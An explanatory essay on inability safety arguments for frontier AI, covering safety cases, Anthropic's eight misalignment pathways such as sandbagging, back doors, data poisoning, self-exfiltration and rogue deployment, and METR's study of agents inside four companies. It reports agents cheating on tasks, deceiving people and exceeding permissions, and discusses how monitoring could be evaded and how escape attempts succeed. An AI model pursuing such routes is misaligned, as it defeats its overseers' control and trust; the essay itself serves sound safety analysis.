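# Inability arguments that a model could not cause catastrophe even if misaligned

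## What the argument says and the terms it uses

Before a company releases a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, it has to judge whether the model could do damage on a very large scale. The risk depends partly on the people who will use the model and partly on the model itself, which may act on aims that its developers and users would reject. AI researchers call this misalignment, and they do not yet have a reliable way to show that a model is free of it. An inability argument does not require them to show this. It is the argument that the model is not skilled enough to cause a catastrophe, so its aims make little difference to the risk.

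Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe through misaligned action, a model would need certain abilities.
2. This model lacks at least one of those abilities.
3. So this model's goals, whatever they are, cannot produce a catastrophe in this setting.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether the premises are true. Some are claims about what a model can do, which developers test. Others are about what a catastrophe requires, which depends on facts about computer networks, laboratories, company security and other people. A developer can test a model thoroughly and still be wrong about these requirements.

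The words "at least one" also raise a complication, because a catastrophe could come about through more than one pathway, and different pathways require different abilities. A model that cannot complete a week-long project might still be able to write one very damaging piece of code. A single missing ability therefore rules out catastrophe only if every pathway requires it. Otherwise the developer has to find a missing ability for each pathway, and the check does not cover any pathway that nobody thought of.

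Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model it released in 2025, is a good example. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), written by six outside reviewers, describes the argument's structure. The company claimed that a misaligned model can do severe harm only if it has both the stealth of a top human operator and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. It then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these, and so could not do such harm. The reviewers had many criticisms, but they credited the company with making a clear claim that avoids the harder problem of proving the model aligned.

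### Safety cases and the line for catastrophe

Developers usually make the argument inside a larger document called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The practice comes from older industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, people in those industries began to doubt that fixed design rules were enough, because the rules did not push developers to assess the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until its developer convinces them otherwise. The document states an objective, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which they hold. In the paper's sample case, the objective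 is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The sample case uses an inability argument, which is that the system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to".

AI developers are far from being able to support a number like that. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) explained why the AI company Anthropic had called its own analysis a "risk report" rather than a safety case. In other fields, he said, a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of experience with failure rates, and AI safety has neither. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly objects that AI researchers have adopted the term but departed from the way safety-critical industries understand it.

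A catastrophe is harm above the severity threshold that a given safety case sets, and these thresholds vary widely. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as an example. Buhl and colleagues set the threshold higher, at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for handling severe risks from AI, set no exact threshold. They place a self-driving car crash below it and the permanent destruction of humanity above it, and leave everything between for society to decide. The outside reviewers of the Gemini case objected that nobody can review a safety claim whose central term is undefined. They set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands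 of casualties from a single incident.

The lower the threshold for severe harm, the less skill a model needs to cross it, and the sooner an inability argument fails. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. This counts as severe harm under the reviewers' threshold, but almost certainly not under the one Buhl and colleagues use.

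### Capability, disposition and affordances

Shah and colleagues use the word misalignment only for harm that a model knowingly causes against its developer's intent. They call it misuse when a user intends the harm and directs the model towards it, and a mistake when the model does not realise what it is doing. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An inability argument against misalignment does not rule out harm from mistakes. The limited capabilities it relies on may even make mistakes more likely, since Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among the remedies.

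Capability is what a model is able to do, and disposition (some researchers say propensity) is what it tends to do. For example, a locksmith is able to open his neighbour's front door, but a decent one doesn't. The evaluation non-profit METR separates the two in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report sorts its findings into means (which harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). An inability argument concerns only means.

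Skill also differs from affordances, which are the access, tools and permissions a model has. A model that can write a working attack on a bank's computers but has no network connection has the skill and lacks the affordance. Researchers disagree about whether a missing affordance can support an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues rule this out by requiring the model to be harmless in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, accept an argument that holds for only one deployment. They point out that a model with superhuman powers of persuasion could do little with them in a job where it only sorts items into categories. But they warn that a highly autonomous model could acquire new access that nobody meant to give it.

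That warning seems a good reason to distinguish a model that lacks a capability from one that is only restricted from using it. Somebody can widen a model's permissions in an afternoon, and the safety case will then no longer describe the actual system. Some company policies already make this distinction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety framework with separate entries for a model that is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously and a model that cannot do harm because it is confined by containers and restricted permissions.

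### The four families of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments available to a developer into four families. They explain them by comparing the AI system to a robber and the catastrophe to the theft of a diamond.

| Family | Claim | Why the diamond is safe | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The robber is an infant | The system's skill |
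| Control | The system could not cause one under the restrictions around it | The robber is in jail | Its skill and the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause one but reliably behaves as intended | The robber does not steal | Its disposition |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the system safe | The head of the security firm says so | The adviser's competence and honesty |

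Inability arguments are the only family that needs neither a claim about the model's goals nor any safeguards. A control argument also makes no claim about the model's goals, because it assumes that the model will pursue its best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. But it does depend on safeguards, so monitoring has to work and nobody can be able to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it elsewhere. A trustworthiness argument needs no safeguards, but the developer must show that the model will keep behaving well in situations no tester tried. A deference argument relies on the judgment of another AI system, so that system has to be trusted instead.

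To make an inability argument, a developer starts with a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. They list strategies by which the model, or someone using it, could cause a catastrophe if it were free of all restrictions. One strategy that Clymer and colleagues list is for a model to survive and copy itself on the internet at a profit until it has a great deal of money. Instead of testing this directly, the red team picks a safe and much easier proxy task, such as using a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. If the model fails even after extra training on human demonstrations, the developer infers that it could not carry out the full strategy. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable as it learns or as people build better software around it, and that the red team was inventive enough to find the strategies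 that matter. The argument is stronger if the model fails even at easy versions of a task, because that leaves a wider margin than failing only at the hardest version.

The extra training is also meant to counter sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If a model might be sandbagging, failing a test doesn't show that it lacks the ability. So although the argument has no premise about the model's goals, the evidence for it may need one, at least once models are capable of failing on purpose.

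### Harm inability and scheming inability

Harm inability is the claim that a model could not cause catastrophe even if it tried and nothing stopped it. Scheming inability is the claim that a model with misaligned aims could not hide and pursue them well enough to matter.

Balesni and colleagues show where each claim does its work. They break the risk from scheming, which means pursuing misaligned aims while hiding them from the people in charge, into three factors:

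P(catastrophe through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(catastrophe, if it schemes)

Scheming inability makes the first factor small, and harm inability makes the last one small. The middle factor is about disposition. A developer who knows nothing about a model's goals can be careful and set the middle factor to one. If the last factor, the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model, is one in a million, the product still cannot exceed one in a million. Balesni and colleagues use the formula only to organise the reasoning and do not expect anyone to fill in such numbers accurately.

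Scheming inability depends more on safeguards than the claim that a model lacks the skills to cause catastrophe. It assumes that somebody will notice a model that schemes badly and stop it in time, whereas a model without the skills would fail even if nobody were watching. Scheming inability also assumes that a model has to scheme to do catastrophic harm, which is not obvious, since a short run of open and rapid actions might be enough.

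Scheming inability has a practical advantage. Shah and colleagues observe that tests of the abilities behind scheming cover many pathways to harm at once, so a developer need not devise a separate test for each one. However, models will probably pass these tests sooner than they pass tests for particular harms, which would make the argument fail earlier.

### From the 2024 proposals to Google DeepMind's 2025 report

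Developers relied on inability arguments before anyone wrote them down. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, which the British government's AI Security Institute wrote for cyber risks, describes inability as the implicit argument behind every use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. Clymer and colleagues gave the argument an explicit structure in March 2024. They rated its potential strength as high but its scalability as weak, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. They expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and finally on deference.

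Later that year, Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* considered how to argue that a model is safe when inability arguments no longer apply. It concerns models at the company's AI Safety Level 4, which might enable catastrophic misuse or be able to copy themselves and do AI research on their own. In one sketch, researchers use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for patterns associated with deception or malign planning. Another assumes the model may be hostile, so it limits where the model runs and uses weaker, trusted models to monitor it. The third lets the model reason on a scratchpad hidden from the reward system, to examine whether training rewards deception. Each sketch replaces the claim that the model lacks the skill to cause catastrophe with a claim about its goals or the safeguards around it. Anthropic presented the sketches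 as hypothetical and acknowledged that none fully addressed the risk of sabotage.

In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind still considered an inability safety case appropriate for the models of that time, but wrote that it "may stop applying soon". They proposed that developers reuse their existing misuse tests for particular pathways, such as cyberattacks. For dangers specific to misalignment, developers could test whether a model understands its own deployment, whether it can work out that hiding its aims or gaining power would serve them, and whether it can act subtly enough to escape notice. In October, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) still cited Claude Opus 4's limited capability as one reassurance, alongside its apparent lack of dangerous goals, but did not find the two sufficient without a closer look at each pathway.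 A month later, Bowman called the capability argument "pretty dubious" for simple forms of sabotage, assuming nobody is monitoring the model.

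## How misalignment cases differ from misuse cases

Developers designed most of their inability tests for human attackers. Bowman and colleagues noted in October 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy had so far come into force mainly to address serious misuse by people, and that its commitments on harm originating in a model's own behaviour had yet to take effect. Google DeepMind has proposed reusing misuse tests for misalignment, which is practical because the tests already exist. But the two arguments need different evidence, so a test that settles one may not settle the other.

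In a misuse case, a person who wants to do harm turns to the model for help. That person usually also has a plan, some money and the ability to do physical work, so the developer has to show that the model would add too little to matter. In a misalignment case there is no such person, so the model has to come up with the plan, obtain the money and access it needs, get any physical work done and recover when something goes wrong. The developer has to show that the model could not carry out the whole process.

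### Uplift and end-to-end ability

Researchers call the model's contribution in a misuse case uplift. One way to write it is as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(the person succeeds with the model) − P(the person succeeds without it)

End-to-end ability is a single probability, the chance that the model succeeds with no human attacker at all.

The uplift a model provides depends on who is using it, so a developer has to say which people a misuse case is about. Suppose a model is good at nine of an attack's ten steps but always fails at the tenth. It can't complete the attack alone, but it provides enormous uplift to someone who can do only the tenth step, because that person can now carry out the whole attack. A better model that can do all ten steps could complete the attack alone, yet it would provide almost no uplift to a professional hacker who could already do them.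 It would provide a great deal to a beginner, who would only have to ask.

A human partner also catches mistakes. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt, it will complete all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). A person who notices each failed step and asks the model to try again could bring that close to 100%. A model working alone gets this benefit only if it can spot its own errors.

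### The cyber template, a worked misuse case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the most detailed misuse argument of this kind. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues did not put a number on "unacceptable", because they thought nobody could yet measure AI risk reliably enough to check a model against a number.

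Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which nobody has seen yet. A developer can test for conventional attacks because past experience shows what they involve. For novel attacks, the developer instead promises to monitor for them, revise the safety case if any appear, and take the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could occur before anyone can respond, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

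For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models that each name an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This attacker might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from a novice with no technical skill to a well-resourced nation state, and any help that moves an attacker to a higher tier counts as uplift. The developer has to test at least the risk models that require the least sophisticated capabilities. The AI Security Institute reasons that a system incapable of the easiest harmful actions is very likely to be incapable of harder ones.

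The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. To set the thresholds, evaluators need to know how people at different tiers score with only internet search. The claim holds if the non-expert, with the model's help, still performs below a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Evaluators can run the test with human volunteers who chat with the model, or have the model attempt the exercises as an agent, with or without hints.

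Even inability arguments about misuse have weak points. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than real criminals, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly. The template measures whether attackers become more skilled, but not whether they attack more often. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as domain-specific and limited in the kinds of claims and evidence it covers.

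### The same template with no human attacker

Goemans and colleagues left models that act alone to later research. To adapt their template to a misaligned model, a developer would have to change each line, roughly as follows.

| Part of the argument | Misuse version | Misalignment version |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Running the model anywhere, including inside the company before release, poses no unacceptable risk from actions it takes on its own |
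| Risk model | A non-expert uses the model to attack infrastructure | The model uses its own access to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in company code |
| Easiest case | The one that calls for the least sophisticated capabilities | The pathway that demands least of the model, given its access |
| Proxy tasks | Exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses | Whole projects, including choosing a target, getting resources and staying unnoticed |
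| Threshold | The non-expert with the model stays below apprentice level | The model succeeds too rarely to matter, counting every attempt it could make |
| Test conditions | Volunteers with a chatbot, or an agent that may get hints | An agent with no hints and the tools it has in real use |
| Unforeseen attacks | Watch for them and withdraw the model | The same, but allowing for a model that tries to evade the watching |

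In a misuse case, a developer can roughly rank human attackers by skill and reason upwards from the least skilled. This ranking is lost in a misalignment case because a model's abilities are more uneven. It may write better code than an apprentice and still lose track of a project that an apprentice would finish. The easiest pathway to catastrophe also depends on what the model has access to. For an agent that already edits a company's code, hiding a flaw there may be much easier than breaking into a power station. A model's failure at one supposedly easy pathway is therefore weaker evidence about the others than it would be in a misuse case.

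Misalignment cases also need a different kind of threshold. In misuse cases, evaluators compare people who have the model with people who don't. When the model acts alone, there is no comparison group, so the developer needs an absolute standard for how much ability is too much. To set that standard, the developer has to work out what a catastrophe would require.

Proxy tasks have to cover more in a misalignment case than in a misuse case, because a misaligned model has no human attacker to help it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the designers have already chosen the target, built the practice system and made sure there is something to find. A model that fails easy exercises, after a serious effort to get its best performance, is unlikely to manage a real attack alone. But a model that passes them may still be unable to do the parts the designers did for it. Anthropic's April 2026 *Alignment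 Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview also examines abilities that are not in the cyber template, including reasoning that people cannot read and secret keeping, which a human attacker could do in a misuse case.

### What makes the misalignment argument easier

A misaligned model needs more abilities to cause a catastrophe than a model assisting a criminal does, so it can fail in more ways. According to *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a blog post about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, part of the company's argument is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the routes it considered, and that the models it assessed were not capable enough to do so. The post describes this as more of a heuristic than an argument, which seems fair, since a long list of requirements is reassuring only if each one is necessary.

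The lack of a human partner matters most where harm requires physical work. Someone who wants to make a poison can buy ingredients and mix them, while a model would have to find people to do it. The lack matters less when the harm takes place entirely on computers or the harmful act is short. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (Bowman et al., 2025) is strongly reassuring about plans that need long, reliable and undetected work, but less so about one-off actions.

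Some of a model's millions of users will surely want to do harm, whereas the model itself may have no harmful aims. That possibility lowers the overall risk from misalignment, but it doesn't strengthen an inability argument, which assumes that the model is trying to cause a catastrophe.

### What makes it harder

A misaligned model may start from a much better position than any outside attacker, because it may already work on systems that the attacker would have to break into. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said that it was using Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, for work on model training, security and safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. Anthropic considered serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical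 staff with very little oversight. The relevant skill is the ability to do this technical work, which developers are trying hard to improve.

A misalignment case has to start earlier than a misuse case because a misaligned model could cause harm before anyone outside the company can use it. Goemans and colleagues designed their template for the decision to deploy a model, but Anthropic uses its frontier models internally before releasing them. As of July 2026, only its own staff used its most capable model. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from external use to be unlikely compared with harm from internal use. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents it had studied inside four AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to set up a small rogue deployment, in which AI agents work on their own without human knowledge or permission.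 Such a deployment would fall far short of a catastrophe, but it would not need an outside attacker.

Companies also run many copies of a model at once. A model that completes an attack 35% of the time would succeed at least once in five attempts about 88% of the time, if the attempts were independent and failure had no consequences. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, because identical copies tend to make the same mistakes and, Anthropic argues, repeated attempts make it more likely that somebody will notice one. Still, a test of a single agent is weak evidence about thousands working together. Clymer and colleagues think it is generally impractical to apply safety arguments like these to large collections of AI systems.

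Misuse cases can also draw on a long record of real crimes, which shows who attacks, how, and with what resources. Misaligned models have hardly any such record, so most of the risk falls into the category that the cyber template addresses by monitoring. The closest precedents are accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had put them on the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. These incidents show that models can break into real systems without a human attacker guiding them, which Goemans and colleagues still considered speculative in 2024. They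 are poor evidence about how often a misaligned model would succeed, because the testers supplied the task and had told the models that none of it was real.

Finally, the model might not cooperate with the test. Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging less relevant to a case that deals only with misuse. One likely reason is that a criminal also needs the model's best work and may have the same trouble getting it as the tester. A misaligned model could underperform in tests and then use its full ability for its own goals. It could also think of strategies that the testers missed. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), which treats the model as the attacker, warns that a red team's efforts stop being a credible upper limit on what the model could do once it is comparable to human experts. The warning concerns control arguments, but an inability argument that depends on a red team's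 list of strategies has the same problem.

### Why one result does not settle the other

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 has an example in each direction.

The model had high levels of knowledge in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic did not rely on an inability argument to rule out its misuse for known types of chemical and biological weapons. It relied on safeguards, including real-time conversation filters and controls on who can get exemptions. The danger was that an individual or small group would combine the model's knowledge with their own laboratory work. The model might still be unable to produce such a weapon by itself, since it would need a laboratory, materials and somebody to do the work. A developer that can no longer use an inability argument for misuse could therefore still use one for misalignment, at least for this pathway.

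Anthropic claimed inability for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, judging that Opus 4.6 could neither give useful uplift to well-resourced groups nor help novices enough to develop such weapons. That judgement has almost no bearing on sabotage inside an AI company, which takes ordinary programming and research skills. In simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed AI agents covertly changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later, neither of which requires knowledge of weapons. Anthropic did argue that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason out of sight would make ambitious sabotage very difficult, but only with monitoring and security in place. It also relied on evidence that the model had no dangerous goals. Taking all this together, it rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible", which is lower than its rating for new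 weapons, the risk for which it had claimed inability.

The case against misuse can depend on the case against misalignment. When a model is too capable for a simple misuse argument, its developer has to rely on safeguards. The AI Security Institute notes that a case based on safeguards must still show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. Otherwise the model might work around the safeguards itself. A developer who can no longer make the inability argument against misalignment may therefore have to rebuild its case against misuse too.

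## The routes to catastrophe and the capabilities each one needs

A developer needs a list of the ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe before it can work out which missing abilities would prevent one. Anthropic published such a list in its August 2026 risk report, which mainly covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model, called Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic uses both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

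The list assumes that a model already has powerful access inside an organisation, much as a trusted employee would. The danger is that the model uses this access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, and so makes serious harm more likely later on. Anthropic leaves out honest mistakes, such as sloppy code. It names eight pathways:

1. A model does worse work than it could across a wide range of safety research, so that people are less prepared for later models. Anthropic calls this diffuse sandbagging.
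2. A model sabotages a particular piece of safety research, for example by altering a result so that a dangerous model looks safe.
3. A model hides a back door in the company's code for a later misaligned model to use.
4. A model poisons the data that the company will use to train its successors, so that they turn out misaligned as well.
5. A model copies its own weights to computers outside the company and runs there with nobody in control of it. Researchers call the copying self-exfiltration.
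6. A model starts a rogue deployment inside the company's own systems and keeps it going.
7. A model sabotages research at another large AI developer.
8. A model distorts the decisions of a major government that relies on it.

Anthropic's February 2026 report lists the same eight routes under slightly different names. The company also argues that harm by any other route is unlikely, but this argument depends on how well anyone can foresee such routes.

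Most of the eight pathways would not be catastrophic by themselves. A back door does nothing until somebody uses it, and poisoned data matters only once the company has trained a new model on it. This is a problem for inability arguments because one model need not have all the abilities a pathway requires. Today's model could do the first, fairly easy part, and a more capable successor could do the rest. So a developer has to consider what its current model could set up for later ones, as well as show that it could not complete a pathway alone.

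### Which abilities recur

The table shows which abilities each pathway seems to require. "Essential" means an attempt would probably fail without the ability, and "helpful" means the attempt would be harder without it. The entries are judgements based on what each pathway involves. The table omits ordinary programming skill because current models have plenty of it.

| Pathway | Long-term planning | Awareness and stealth | Getting money or computing power | AI research skill | Persuasion | Keeping to one goal |
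|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging | – | Essential | – | Helpful | – | Essential |
| 2. Sabotage of particular safety research | Helpful | Essential | – | Essential | Helpful | – |
| 3. Back doors in code | – | Essential | – | Helpful | – | Helpful |
| 4. Poisoned training data | Helpful | Essential | – | Essential | – | Helpful |
| 5. Escape and independent operation | Essential | Essential | Essential | Helpful | Helpful | Essential |
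| 6. Lasting rogue deployment inside the company | Essential | Essential | Essential | Helpful | – | Essential |
| 7. Sabotage at other AI developers | Helpful | Essential | – | Essential | Helpful | Essential |
| 8. Distorted government decisions | Helpful | Essential | – | – | Essential | Essential |
| Number of pathways where it is essential | 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

Awareness and stealth are the only abilities that all eight pathways require. If a model clearly lacked them, a developer could rule out every pathway, so Anthropic's own argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Lacking one of the other abilities would rule out far fewer pathways. For instance, a model that can't raise money could still take six of the eight.

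Even the amount of stealth required differs greatly between pathways. A model that sandbags research by deliberately underperforming only has to look mediocre, and Anthropic accepts that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. A model that runs copies of itself inside a company has to stay hidden for weeks, possibly from people searching for it. A model could therefore fail a demanding test of stealth and still be stealthy enough to sandbag research.

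Hiding a back door requires the fewest abilities. The model already has access because its job is to edit code, and it may need only a few minutes. Because the work is short, keeping to one goal matters less than it does for most other routes. A stable goal still helps, because the back door is useful only if a later model finds it and is disposed to use it.

Escape and lasting rogue deployment require the most capability. Anthropic also considers them the most likely routes to irreversible harm, whereas engineers can remove a back door once they find it. So inability arguments seem to be strongest for the pathways where a mistake would be hardest to correct. Anthropic does not rely on inability alone for these two, and argues that it would probably stop either one before serious damage occurred. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not convinced that the company could reliably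 prevent future escapes, and sees no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm.

### Where inability enters the risk calculation

Anthropic also gives a formula for the risk from these pathways. It divides misalignment into three types. Known misalignment is any kind that the company has reason to think its models have. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic includes the two unknown types only where they are severe, meaning that they could contribute to one of the pathways. The risk is then a sum over the three types:

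risk = Σ P(misalignment of this type) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm not prevented

The formula leaves out misalignment that someone engineers on purpose, which Anthropic discusses separately. thezvi points out that the formula is true by definition and says he does not know how anyone would add up the harm. It is still useful for seeing which reason supports which part of the argument.

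Inability mainly lowers the second factor, the harm that misalignment would cause if nobody prevented it, much as harm inability lowers the last factor in the formula from Balesni and colleagues. But here skill also affects the third factor, the share of that harm people fail to prevent, since a model that hides better leaves people fewer chances to stop it. Suppose a type of misalignment has a 1% probability and would cause 5% of a full catastrophe on average, and people would fail to prevent a tenth of that harm. The product is one in 20,000. If a more capable model raises the second and third factors to 50% each, the product becomes one in 400, fifty times higher, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned.

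Anthropic uses a different argument for each type. It rates the probability of known misalignment as high because it has already seen examples, but it says the expected harm is low, mainly because its models seem to be trying to do their assigned tasks well even when they misbehave. That is a claim about the models' disposition, so a low estimate of harm is not always evidence that a model is unable to cause it.

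Anthropic does rely on inability for context-dependent misalignment. In sub-claim 4.5 of the report, it argues that a model with this type of misalignment would have to get too many things right to cause a catastrophe. This sub-claim matters a great deal if Anthropic is wrong about how rare such misalignment is. thezvi objects that the relevant context might be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misalignment that looks narrow to a tester could then affect a large share of real use, and the difference between the two unknown types would offer little comfort.

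Pervasive misalignment is the worst of the three cases, and Anthropic does not rate its expected harm. Anthropic relies on such misalignment being very unlikely, and is only moderately confident that it could prevent the harm if the misalignment occurred anyway. That seems reasonable, because a model that was misaligned almost everywhere without anyone noticing would probably be better at hiding than Anthropic believes, and Anthropic's estimates of the model's other abilities might be wrong too. But if those estimates can't be relied on, inability is not a separate layer of protection in the case where one would be most useful.

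The total is the sum of the three products, so it is at least as large as the largest of them. A convincing argument that context-dependent misalignment could do little harm leaves the other two products unchanged.

### METR's study of agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is an outside assessment of one of these pathways, rogue deployment inside an AI company, and covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before acting. The companies also shared private information about what their models could do and how they used and monitored them. METR also drew on its own tests and public sources. METR researcher David Rein had spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned model.

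On means, METR found that when progress was easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. One benchmark required them to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. Rein wrote down 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

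This gap matters because a pathway to catastrophe usually includes both kinds of work. 80,000 Hours explains that agents do best when they can make many small attempts, get quick feedback and keep improving. A model writing a program can run it and see what breaks, but a model trying to avoid notice can't safely experiment in the same way, because one failed experiment may reveal it. High scores on programming benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model could carry out a long secret project.

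On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. On one difficult programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. But an agent may not need to seek long-term power to start a rogue deployment, since 80,000 Hours suggests that extra computing power could help it finish its work. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model, found that the account had run out of credit, and went online to find a free substitute.

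On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many cases of bad behaviour, but that its quality varied and a determined attacker could get past it. Rein thought that a misaligned model taking many actions at Anthropic would still get caught within days, or weeks at most.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but "did not have the means to make them highly robust". An agent could take over roughly the computing power available to the employee it worked for, run other agents on it, and hide this from an employee who wasn't looking closely. It could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a priority.

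The sixth pathway is therefore easy to start but hard to sustain, and METR's finding of inability applies only to sustaining it. A rogue deployment that lasts three days could still do harm by planting a back door, which is the third pathway and requires far fewer abilities. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility but expects the company to find and reverse most of the damage after catching the model.

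The study also calls for caution because any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, and each could remove private information about itself from the report. METR acknowledges that it held back some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its main assessment. More importantly, the finding is about models from early 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so we cannot assume that the same limits apply to Mythos 5 or Model 2.

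### The arithmetic of a long chain

METR's conclusion and sub-claim 4.5 both depend on the difficulty of doing many things correctly in a row, when a single serious mistake could end the attempt. To keep a rogue deployment running for weeks, an agent would have to understand what was monitoring it, keep its access working, maintain backup copies and avoid leaving suspicious records. Any records it did leave would have to be consistent with one another if somebody investigated.

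In the earlier example, the model attempts a ten-step attack, gets each step right 90% of the time, and fails if it gets any step wrong. Adding two steps lowers its chance of success from 35% to about 28% (0.9^12).

The plan is much more likely to succeed if the model can recover from mistakes. Suppose it gets a second try at each step, nobody notices the first failure, and the second try is as likely to work as the first. Both tries fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so each step succeeds 99% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds 89% of the time (0.99^12), about three times as often as without second tries, even though the model is no better at first attempts.

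More generally, if *p* is the chance that the first try works, *u* the chance that a failure goes unnoticed, and *r* the chance that the second try works, then:

P(step succeeds) = p + (1 − p) × u × r

The table gives the results for twelve steps when the first try works 90% of the time.

| After a failed first try | Each step succeeds | All twelve succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt ends | 90% | 28% |
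| Nobody notices, and the second try works 90% of the time | 99% | 89% |
| Nobody notices, and the second try works half the time | 95% | 54% |
| Somebody notices half the failures and ends the attempt; otherwise the second try works 90% of the time | 94.5% | 51% |
| The second try always repeats the mistake | 90% | 28% |

If people monitoring the model catch half of its failed steps, its chance of success falls from 89% to 51%, even though its skill is unchanged. An inability argument that assumes mistakes will stop the model therefore depends partly on someone noticing them.

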